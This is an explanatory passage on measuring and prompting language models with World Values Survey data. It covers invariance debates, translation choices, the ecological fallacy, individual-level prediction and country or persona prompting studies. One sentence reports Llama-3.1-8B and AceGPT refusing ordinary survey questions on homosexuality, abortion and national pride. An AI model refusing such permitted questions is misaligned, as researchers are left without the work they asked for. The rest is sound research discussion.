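Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) developed the earlier defence in *Non-invariance?*, arguing that a failed invariance test is inconclusive and has little practical consequence because value indices are formative. In a reflective measure, an underlying value causes the answers, as flu causes a fever and a cough, so the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the answers define the score, much as income, schooling and life expectancy might define a country's level of development. The answers need not correlate, and a high score on one question can make up for a low score on another.

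The standard invariance tests therefore do not apply to a formative index, and there are few other ways to check one. Sokolov accepts the formative approach for some purposes, and in *Comparability of Formative Measures* (2021) he uses it to defend a measure of authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy that fails even the configural test. But he also describes comparability tests designed for formative measures as somewhat self-contradictory, because they imitate the tests for reflective ones.

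In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) rejected several of Welzel and colleagues' main arguments as conceptually and statistically wrong. They objected that Welzel and colleagues gave too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative and ignored how much harder this makes validating a questionnaire. They also worked through two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

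Both sides' arguments raise problems for profiles built on the axes of the map. If the critics are right, a country's position reflects both its values and its people's habits of answering. Part of the 4.10-unit distance between GPT-4o and Jordan, for instance, could then come from how Jordanians use the scales. If Welzel and his colleagues are right, the positions are useful for comparing countries, but they also argue that the parts of an index need not go together in individuals. A profile that describes one person as having "strong self-expression values" would then suggest opinions that the person may well not hold. A formative score also doesn't show which answers produced it. Someone who signs petitions and trusts strangers can have the same score as someone who is happy and accepts homosexuality.

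Profiles that quote single answers avoid much of the dispute over whether a question measures the same thing in every country. "On a scale from 1 to 10, you rate the justifiability of divorce at 4" is an accurate record either way. If a developer only wants the model to give that person's answer to the same question in the same wording, the profile does not depend on comparisons with other countries.

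The difficulty returns when the model has to infer what the 4 means for another situation. A model that learned mostly from English text may interpret the answer as an American's 4, although in country B it would indicate a much more liberal person. Quoting single answers also does not protect against translation errors. One bad translation has less effect on an index of ten items, but a profile that quotes the mistranslated item states something false about the person.

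### Official translations, machine translations and English

A researcher can put survey questions to a model in the official translation, a machine translation of the English text, or the English text itself. The official translation has the wording that respondents heard, including any mistakes. No respondent answered the machine-translated wording. WorldValuesBench and the training examples of PLURAL use the English text.

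The Iranian item shows how the choice can matter. A machine translation of "Having the army rule" into Persian today would probably mean "military government". That is a better translation than the one from 2000, but it matches the answers from 2000 less well, because people then heard "strong government". A model that correctly predicted Iranian views on military government would appear badly wrong when compared with those answers, whether it was given the new translation or the English version.

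The official wording is usually the best choice for testing a model. But an official translation with a mistake in it is a poor source for a value profile, because the profile would attribute a view to people who never expressed it. When writing profiles, it helps to compare the official wording with the English and leave out items that differ. Kurzman found most of the local questionnaires on the WVS website when he was writing, though not those for Pakistan.

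In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a large model write English conversations between characters from China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, then trained smaller models on these conversations. They tested the models on 44 WVS questions about social values, using the profiles of 1,000 real respondents per country. For every country except the United Kingdom, they repeated the test in the local language, using GPT-4 to translate the questions and prompts.

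Training in English also improved the average results in the other languages. Qwen2.5-7B's answer distributions had not moved closer to the survey's in the English test, but in the local languages they moved slightly closer, and its accuracy on individual answers rose by 1.43 percentage points. So what a model learns from English examples can carry over to other languages, at least to these widely spoken ones. The researchers did not try the official translations, which might have given different results.

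### Agreement with the survey by country

Liu and colleagues, the Kyoto group whose work with the 144 WVS questions was discussed earlier, used the official WVS translations in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. It is the broadest study of how models' agreement with the WVS depends on country, language and time. They tested eight models (Aya-23, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), although the paper gives the number as seven.

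They removed questions that a model could not sensibly answer, such as factual ones and those about the respondent's last 12 months. They scored each model's estimated percentages as 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over the remaining questions. A score of 0.86 therefore means an average shift of about 1.3 points on a ten-point question.

GPT-5 had the best average score over the 66 countries and territories, at 0.862. To judge these scores, Liu and colleagues compared them with a simple baseline that predicts the same answer distribution for every country, namely the average across all of them. Aya-23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did not beat this baseline for any country. The other five models beat it for only a few countries, most of them rich.

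DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 for Chile, almost as high as for the United States, and it also did well on Slovakia and Mongolia. But the world average was closer than the model to people's answers in Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia. People in these countries give answers close to the average, so a model can score well without much information about them. For the United States, the model and the average were about equally close.

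DeepSeek-R1's pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's, and it was not especially close to Chinese opinion, even though a Chinese company made it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models share much of their training text, which would explain the similarity.

The rankings of countries changed little when the researchers shuffled the options, gave three formatting examples instead of five, or changed the percentages in the examples. The countries' new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.96 or above for most models, and always at 0.97 or above for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

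### Agreement by language

To test the effect of language, Liu and colleagues chose ten countries where the WVS had used a single language that the models support. They took the questions from the official questionnaires, had GPT-4 translate the instructions, and checked the translations by hand. They tested each language in three settings: with no mention of a country, with a country prompt, and with a country prompt plus the real answer distributions for five questions from that country. The table gives the average score of the eight models for nine of the countries.

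| Country | No country: English | No country: local language | Country prompt: English | Country prompt: local language | Real examples: English | Real examples: local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.877 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
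| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.866 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.876 |

In Russia, the tenth country, the score rose from 0.859 in English to 0.877 in Russian when the prompt named no country. Using the local language improved the score in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons across all models, countries and settings.

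The averages don't support the abstract's further claim that language steers a model more effectively than existing methods, at least when language is used on its own. Over the nine countries in the table, switching to the local language gives 0.860, compared with 0.858 for a country prompt in English and 0.869 for real examples in English. Language is most useful when combined with these methods, raising the average to 0.871 with the country prompt and 0.882 with the real examples.

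The effect may arise partly because the model infers the country from the language. Vietnamese and Japanese are each associated with one country, and both brought large gains when the prompt named no country. Spanish, the language of 12 countries in the survey, brought only small gains. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Spanish prompt produces roughly the average opinion across the Spanish-speaking world. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the local language usually helped even when the prompt named the country, and Korean, which is also associated with one country, brought only a small gain.

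Smaller models benefited less reliably. Without a country prompt, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 0.854 to 0.882 for Germany when the questions were in German, but the 14-billion version fell from 0.860 to 0.847. With questions in Chinese, the two smallest versions got worse and the four larger ones improved.

These results seem to contradict Durmus and colleagues' experiment, in which translating the questions did not bring a model's answers closer to those of the language's speakers. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Liu and colleagues used newer models, official translations instead of a model's translations, only WVS questions, and percentages stated by the models instead of the probabilities they assigned to answer letters. Testing whether the official wording matters would require giving the same models both translations of the same questions.

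None of the ten countries is in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia, where several of the lowest scores occur, so the study offers no direct evidence that Arabic or Bengali prompts would help a developer working on Egypt or Bangladesh.

### Agreement by wave

Liu and colleagues also asked which period's opinions the models reflect. They took 75 questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7 (2005 to 2023) and compared the models' answers with respondents' answers in each wave. The models' answers were closest to those from wave 7. The researchers suggest that this is because the models were trained on recent internet text and ratings from present-day annotators.

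The choice of countries weakens this result. For each model, the researchers kept only countries where its wave 7 score was within 0.02 of the score for the world average, and they excluded three models that had fewer than five such countries. Since most models score below the world average in most countries, this rule tends to select countries where the model happens to fit wave 7 unusually well, and some of that advantage would disappear in any other wave.

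The selected countries are also mostly rich. DeepSeek-R1's list is Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. In several of these places, opinion on subjects such as homosexuality has become more liberal since 2005. A model with liberal default answers would match the latest wave best there, whatever the age of its training text. Countries where opinion became less liberal would be a better test.

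## From national averages to individual people

A national average can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the person typing into a chatbot. Someone who moves from one to the other risks the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only between group averages. ("Ecological" is an old term for statistics about areas and has nothing to do with nature.)

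### Robinson's census figures

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, the sociologist W. S. Robinson (1950) used the 1930 US census, which covered 97 million people aged ten and over, to demonstrate the problem. He calculated how strongly illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth among individuals, then among the percentages for the 48 states and for nine larger census divisions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

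| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In the first row, the averages make a real relationship look stronger than it was. About 16 percent of Black Americans could not read, compared with 3 percent of white Americans. That is a large gap, but 84 percent of Black Americans could read, so race was a much weaker predictor of a person's literacy than you would expect from a correlation of 0.946.

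In the second row, the state averages wrongly suggest that immigrants were more likely to be literate than native-born people. Illiteracy was more common among immigrants (10 percent) than among the native-born (3 percent), yet the states with the most immigrants had the least illiteracy. Immigrants had mostly settled outside the South, in places where the native-born population was better educated.

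Robinson also worked out how the correlations are related. Rearranged, his equation is

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

where $r$ is the correlation among all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation between the area averages, and $r_w$ the average correlation among people who live in the same area. $\eta_X^2$ is the share of the variation in *X* that lies between areas, and $\eta_Y^2$ is the same share for *Y*.

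Suppose that 10 percent of the variation in each of two survey answers lies between countries, and that the national averages correlate at 0.8. If the answers are unrelated within every country, the correlation across all individuals is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If they correlate at −0.1 within every country, the correlation across all individuals is 0.08 + 0.9 × (−0.1), or −0.01. A scatterplot of the national averages would look the same in both cases.

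Correlations also tend to be stronger for larger areas, as Robinson found when he moved from states to census divisions, because averaging over more people removes more of their individual differences. Correlations across cultural zones, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe, may therefore be stronger than correlations across countries without being better evidence about the people in them.

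### The dispute over trust and democracy

Researchers have had this argument about the WVS itself. In the 1980s, Inglehart proposed that trust in other people, satisfaction with life and opposition to revolution go together in a "civic culture" that helps democracy survive. His national averages fitted the theory well, with a coefficient of 0.74 between civic culture and the number of years a country had been continuously democratic since 1900.

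Seligson (2002), in *The Renaissance of Political Culture or the Renaissance of the Ecological Fallacy?*, tested the theory first on countries and then on individuals. For the country test, he added 17 Latin American countries, bringing the total to 54, and used a current rating of democracy instead of years of democracy. More trusting countries were still more democratic, but the pattern came largely from the rich countries of northern Europe and North America. Once he took income per person into account, trust no longer predicted democracy.

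The results for individuals were worse for the theory. If the three attitudes belong together, people who have one should tend to have the others. In the surveys Inglehart had used, 53 percent of the possible correlations within countries were statistically significant in 1976 and 44 percent in 1981–1983. Seligson gives 31 percent for 1986, but his table shows 15 significant correlations out of 39, which is 38 percent. Many of the significant correlations were tiny, averaging 0.05 in the United States and Australia. In the 1990 WVS, 62 of 127 correlations were significant, and 13 of those went in the wrong direction.

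Seligson then asked whether trusting people prefer democracy to other kinds of government. The correlation was significant in only six of the 17 Latin American countries, and the strongest, in Honduras, was 0.15. In eight countries, average trust was higher among people who preferred authoritarian government. In six Central American countries, he used the three attitudes to predict whether people approved of suppressing protests, meetings and free speech. Only one of the 18 coefficients was both significant and in the direction the theory predicts.

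So a developer who knows that trusting countries tend to be democracies has little reason to write a profile in which a trusting Peruvian strongly supports democracy. Seligson was disputing a claim about countries, but the same evidence counts against such profiles.

Inglehart and Welzel replied in *Political culture and democracy* (2003) that Seligson had confused the two levels himself by treating people's support for democracy as if it were the same as democratic institutions. They argued that democracy has a good image almost everywhere, but that this support is often superficial and only weakly linked to whether a country is democratic. Tolerance, trust and participation, in their view, matter more. This is a reasonable objection to the tests that used people's stated preference for democracy, but it doesn't explain why trust, life satisfaction and opposition to revolution are so loosely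 connected in individuals.

Inglehart and Welzel (2010) returned to the subject in *Changing Mass Priorities*, where they defend the use of national averages. They point out that income per person and fertility rates are also averages of individual data, and that social scientists use them all the time. In their reading, Robinson showed that a relationship at one level can't be assumed to hold at the other, not that averaging is wrong.

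The two sides still disagree about what causes democracy, but neither would accept a correlation between countries as evidence that two values go together in an individual.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

To measure how much a country's average reveals about its people on a single value, researchers usually calculate the share of the variation in that value that lies between countries. Chen and colleagues did much the same for demographic groups.

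*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three datasets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 WVS respondents in 62 countries. People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Differences between countries accounted for a little over 10 percent of the variation on average, with a higher share for conformity, tradition and security than for concern for others, independence and excitement. Only conformity seemed to be both shared within countries and different between them.

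Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two ways the surveys might have hidden larger differences between countries. People may judge themselves against their compatriots, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country reports being average. People in different countries may also use answer scales differently.

If differences between countries account for 10 percent of the variance in answers, knowing a person's country helps very little with guessing their answer. Suppose answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 2.5 points around the world average. Guessing each person's national average instead of the world average would reduce the typical error from 2.5 points to 2.37. Even a share of 36 percent, near the top of the published estimates, would only reduce it to 2 points.

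Some estimates of how much country explains are much lower. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of research on national culture, quotes a figure of 4.2 percent from Geert Hofstede, who popularized scoring countries on cultural dimensions. It also cites a review in which country explained 1.2 percent of the differences in individualism between people.

Estimates of the share of variation in values that lies between countries differ partly because they cover different topics. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) calculated this share for up to 243 variables from wave 7 of the WVS, then repeated the analysis with European data added. Countries differed most on religion, sexuality, trust and social ties, and attitudes to outsiders. They differed less on economic values, science and technology, and the qualities that children should learn. Knowing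 a person's country therefore helps more in predicting their religious views than their views on taxes. The questions about children's qualities are also used in the autonomy index, so not every item on the Inglehart–Welzel map separates countries equally well.

### The case for national culture

Inglehart and Welzel describe the same kind of data very differently, writing in *Changing Mass Priorities* that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them. The share of people who say God is very important in their lives ranges from 98 percent in some countries to 3 percent in others. On their map, university-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as they are from other Americans, so nationality seems to matter more than education.

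Part of the contrast comes from the comparison they chose. They drew an oval on the map to show the average standard deviation within a country, and it fills only a small part of the space that 53 countries cover. This compares a typical deviation within countries with the full range between them. Comparing the standard deviation within countries with that of the national averages would be fairer, and would make the countries look less separate. The map also uses items on which countries differ a great deal, such as those about God and homosexuality, so its axes should separate countries better than most questions do.

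Inglehart and Welzel acknowledge that individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map, although the averages for most other nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from Italy's. If scores on an axis follow a bell curve and two countries' averages are one standard deviation apart, a random person from the lower-scoring country will score above a random person from the higher-scoring one about 24 percent of the time. At two standard deviations, this happens about 8 percent of the time.

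In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case for the nation as a unit of analysis. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so the small share of individual variation that nationality explains is no evidence against national culture. They compare national culture to a gravitational field in which people orbit their country's centre at different distances. Regional and religious subcultures also pull on people, but remain within the nation's orbit.

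Their main evidence depends on what they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged WVS responses by town or region, most of the variation in these averages was between nations. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and social groupings explained almost nothing beyond what nationality explained.

Some of this result follows from arithmetic, because averaging cancels individual differences and leaves national ones intact. The table shows the share of the remaining variation that lies between countries if researchers sort each country's people into random groups and average each group's answers.

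| Share among individuals | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |

Nationality will account for most of the variation between large enough random groups of people from each country, even when it explains 2 percent of the differences between individuals. Real towns, however, are not random groups. If Italian towns differed greatly in their values, their averages would stay far apart however many people the researchers interviewed, and the national share would stay low. So Akaliyski and colleagues have evidence that places within a country resemble each other, which would matter to a developer choosing a default for a whole city. For a single user there is nothing to average, so the table's starting figures apply.

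### One set of percentages, three populations

The percentages for separate questions leave open how the answers combine. Suppose a survey asks whether most people can be trusted and whether the respondent has ever signed a petition, and half the country says yes to each question. All three of these invented populations fit the result:

| Answers | Always the same | Always different | Unrelated |
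|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Trusts people, has not signed | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Has signed, does not trust people | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| No to both | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Correlation between the answers | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Everyone who trusts people in the first population has also signed a petition, while in the second nobody who trusts people has. Robinson made the same observation about his census tables, where the row and column totals don't determine the numbers inside.

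If a developer creates simulated citizens by drawing each answer separately from the national percentages, the result is always the third population, whichever one is real. If the real country is the first or the second, half of the simulated citizens have a combination of answers that no real person gave.

The problem gets worse with more questions. If each person in the first country gives the same answer to all ten such questions, only two of the 1,024 possible combinations occur. A simulated person whose ten answers are drawn separately has about a one in 500 chance of matching anyone there.

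Average scores have the same problem. Trusting others and signing petitions both count towards self-expression values on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If each yes is worth one point, the average score is one in all three populations. A profile with that score describes everyone in the second population but nobody in the first.

The percentages do set some limits. If a share *p* of the country says yes to one question and a share *q* to the other, then

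$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; \text{share saying yes to both} \;\le\; \min(p,\,q)$$

If 50 percent of a country's respondents say yes to each of two questions, the share who say yes to both can be anything from 0 to 50 percent. If 98 percent say yes to one and 90 percent to the other, that share must be between 88 and 90 percent. National percentages are therefore enough to describe most people when nearly everyone agrees, but describing people's answers to questions that divide a country requires respondent-level data.

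The attitudes in Seligson's tests were so weakly connected that drawing them separately would usually come close to the truth. Separate draws would be less accurate for answers about religion, which are more strongly connected, as the next dataset shows.

### IndieValueCatalog

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built IndieValueCatalog from wave 7 of the WVS to study how well some of a person's answers predict their other answers. They wanted to avoid sorting people into demographic groups, because this hides differences within the groups and can encourage stereotypes.

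They rewrote 253 questions as first-person statements. "Could you tell me how secure you feel these days?" became a set of options such as "I feel very secure these days." The finer version has 929 statements, one for each possible answer. The coarser version has 567 because it merges answers on the same side, such as "very secure" and "quite secure". The dataset covers 93,279 people, with an average of 242 statements about values for each person. Another 31 questions supply demographic statements, such as "I'm an immigrant to this country."

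The test works as follows:

1. The researchers set aside 39 questions from 13 subject areas, and repeat this with three different sets of questions.
2. They give the model between 50 and 200 of a person's other statements, that person's demographic statements, or both.
3. For each of the 39 questions, the model chooses the statement that the person is most likely to have picked.
4. The score is the percentage of correct choices, averaged over 800 people from a balanced mix of demographic groups.

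The table gives the main results for GPT-4o and several simpler methods. The researchers also trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on other respondents' answers.

| Method | Coarser version | Finer version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 value statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
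| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Answer of the most similar respondent | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| Vote among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Best trained version of Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Given 50 value statements, GPT-4o scored 60.6 percent on the coarser version, almost the same as with demographics alone. These models are now about two years old, so their scores don't describe current models. The results for the simpler methods depend only on the survey, so they haven't become outdated in the same way.

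The simplest method always picks the most common answer among the survey's respondents, whoever the person is. None of the ten models in the study beat it on the coarser version, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored highest of the ten at 64.7 percent. As with Chen and colleagues' lookup table, the comparison favours the method with access to real survey answers. But it still shows that 200 facts about a person's values did not make up for poor knowledge of how people in general answer.

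The vote among similar respondents does use those facts. It compares the person's 200 statements with everyone else's, finds the respondents who share the most of them, and picks the answer most of those respondents gave. Searching a random 1,600 people instead of the whole pool lowered its score from 73.7 to 70.4 percent. The trained model did slightly better than the vote with far less data, so a language model can learn from examples how people's values are related.

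Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic information alone can't approximate a person's values. GPT-4o's results support this only weakly. The model scored three points higher with 200 value statements than with demographics on the coarser version, but five points lower on the finer version. It may have been bad at using a long list of statements.

Their trained models offer a better test, because training teaches a model how to use each kind of information. On the coarser version, a model trained and tested with demographics scored 67.4 percent, and one trained and tested with value statements scored 73.5 percent. People's stated values do contain more information about their other values than demographics do, but the difference is moderate, and even the best method got about a quarter of the coarser answers and two-fifths of the finer ones wrong.

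The benefit of knowing someone's other answers also depended on the subject. On religious questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37.2 percent with no information to 72.8 percent with 200 value statements, and on trust and social ties it rose from 53.9 to 71.8. On economic questions it barely changed, from 58.3 to 58.0. On the questions behind the post-materialist index, it fell from 34.7 to 30.0, compared with 25 for random guessing. Part of the gain on religion came from the 200 statements including most of what the person said about religion elsewhere in the interview. The result for economics suggests that people's economic views either have little to do with their other answers or are related to them in ways the model didn't capture.

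Accuracy also varied between groups of people. Jiang and colleagues measured this by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the groups in each of 13 demographic categories, such as income or continent, and averaging the results. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had almost the same overall accuracy, but the average standard deviation was 3.0 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Training the small Llama model lowered its average from 3.0 to 2.2. Its accuracy rose by 18 points for South Americans, whose answers it had predicted worst, and by 13 points for people in Oceania.

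The researchers then trained separate models on each continent's respondents. Most did best or second best on their own continent, but of these models, the one trained on Europeans best predicted Africans' answers. A model trained on people from everywhere matched or beat all of them. How a person's values go together may therefore be partly similar across continents, even where the averages are far apart.

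### Countries as mixtures of five value types

Describing a country as a mixture of types is a middle option between a single national average and 93,000 separate people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026). They converted the wave 7 answers of about 95,000 people into scores on ten basic values from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist who worked with Fischer. They then used clustering to group people with similar scores and settled on five types.

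| Type | Share of respondents | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High on stimulation (novelty and excitement) and self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High on power (status and control), with stimulation near zero |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High on power and self-direction |
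| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high on stimulation, power and self-direction |

The types are not nationalities. In Zhang and colleagues' account, countries differ mainly in the proportions of the five types they contain.

This fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that most variation lies within countries, and it shows another way an average can mislead. If half of a country's people are Quiet Conformists and half are Dynamic Challengers, the average citizen has a moderate interest in both novelty and power, which describes neither half. A developer who needs 100 profiles for this country would do better to write 50 of each type than 100 versions of the average.

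The five types may not be natural groups, though. A clustering method divides people into groups whether or not there are gaps between them, and Zhang and colleagues describe human values as a broad, densely connected space. The scores also depend on how they matched survey questions to Schwartz's ten values. Each type summarises only ten scores, so two Curious Idealists can easily disagree about abortion or immigration.

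Zhang and colleagues also placed 106 language models in the same space. Many of the leading models were closest to the Dynamic Challengers, the rarest of the five types. Most of the models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. A model without a profile therefore shouldn't be treated as a citizen of the country it most resembles.

### What a country score reveals about a person

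A national answer distribution gives the odds that one person will answer one question a certain way, and these odds are more useful the more people agree. A developer who assumes that a user considers God very important will be wrong about one time in 50 if 98 percent of people in the user's country say so, but half the time if 50 percent do, which is no better than guessing. The odds apply only to someone who resembles the people in the sample. A user who writes in fluent English from a capital city may not resemble the average respondent in a largely rural country.

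An average is less informative than the full distribution. A national average of 5.5 on the question about God could mean that most people chose 5 or 6, or that half chose 1 and half chose 10. In the second case, a profile that uses 5.5 is wrong about everyone. A position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is even less informative, because it averages over people and also combines different questions.

A country's score provides no evidence about which values go together in a person. Secular countries tend to be more accepting of divorce, but finding out whether secular Jordanians are more accepting of it than religious Jordanians requires respondent-level data from Jordan. Such data often exist, so there is usually no need to guess from country scores.

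Once a person has said something about their own values, their country matters less. When GPT-4o had a person's value statements, adding demographics raised its accuracy only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that used the value statements less effectively, still benefited clearly from demographics. A developer could therefore start with the odds that someone from the user's country holds a given value and let anything the user says about their own values override those odds, but should check that the model uses those statements.

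## Prompting a model with a country or a demographic description

The simplest way to get a model to represent a population is to name a country or describe a demographic persona in the prompt, without including any survey answers. The model fills in the values from what it learned in training, and the developer needs the survey only to check whether the model's answers resemble those of real people.

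### Country prompts on the Inglehart–Welzel map

Tao and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this approach on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model to answer the ten map questions as "an average human being", then as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt. The table shows the average distance on the map between the model's position and the country's.

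| Model | No country named | Country prompt | Countries where the distance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The effect varied widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Naming the country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. A developer who wanted answers close to Finland's would therefore have got much better results by leaving the country out of the prompt. Most of the countries with the largest increases were close to the model's default position, but Taiwan was an exception, with its distance rising from 2.40 to 3.94.

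*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models with a shorter prompt, "You are a citizen of X." It also tried DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts automatically. A language model proposes instructions, and DSPy tries them on a set of countries and keeps the ones that bring the answers closest to the survey. The last column of the table shows the results of the best version on countries not used in the search.

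| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of X" | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt beat the handwritten one for every model except Llama 3.3. With GPT-OSS 120B, it brought the answers 4.29 units closer to Jordan's but only 0.14 units closer to those of the United States. The search and the test used the same ten questions, so the optimised prompts may not help with other questions. Eren and colleagues also warn that a shorter distance on the map does not mean a model will behave appropriately in a conversation.

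Some of these distances also depend on how the researchers phrased the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the map questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, none of which named a country. Ten wordings were neutral in tone, ten friendly and ten combative. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units. Tao and colleagues' ten wordings were all neutral, so averaging over them does not remove this effect.

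Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answer to a question with the differences between models:

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{models}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 alternative wordings differently from the standard one.

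A ratio above 1 means that a single answer can't reliably distinguish one model from another. But a model can be closer to some countries than to others, because countries may differ from one another much more than the models do. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were still on its self-expression side. The other two had no position because Llama-3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride.

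### Four framings compared

A prompt can mention a country without asking the model to be someone from there. Durmus and colleagues, for example, asked how someone from a country would respond. In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether such differences matter. They compared four framings:

- **Language only:** the question in the local language, with no country named.
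- **User:** "I am from Kenya."
- **Persona:** "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
- **Forecast:** "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

The study gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on wave 7 of the WVS, leaving out questions that make little sense for a model, such as how happy it is. It used 13 language-country pairs: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China. With one response per combination, the total was 4 × 4 × 101 × 13 = 21,008 responses.

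When a prompt named a country, Wedgwood and colleagues compared the response with the weighted answers of people interviewed there in the prompt's language. The Canadian results therefore cover only people interviewed in French, and the Kenyan results leave out anyone interviewed in a language other than the prompt's. For the language-only prompts, they used everyone interviewed in that language.

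They scored each response by how much closer it was to the survey than the model's answer in English with no country named:

$$\text{alignment} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

*B* is the English answer, *R* is the answer under the framing, and *H* is the human answer distribution. *d* is the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the dissimilarity index that Glas and Kostenko used for unordered ones. Suppose 60 percent of a country says yes to a question. A model that answers no is 0.6 away from this distribution, and one that answers yes is 0.4 away. If naming the country changes the answer from no to yes, the alignment is 0.2. The remaining distance of 0.4 is unavoidable because a single answer can't match a split distribution.

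| Model | Language only | User | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

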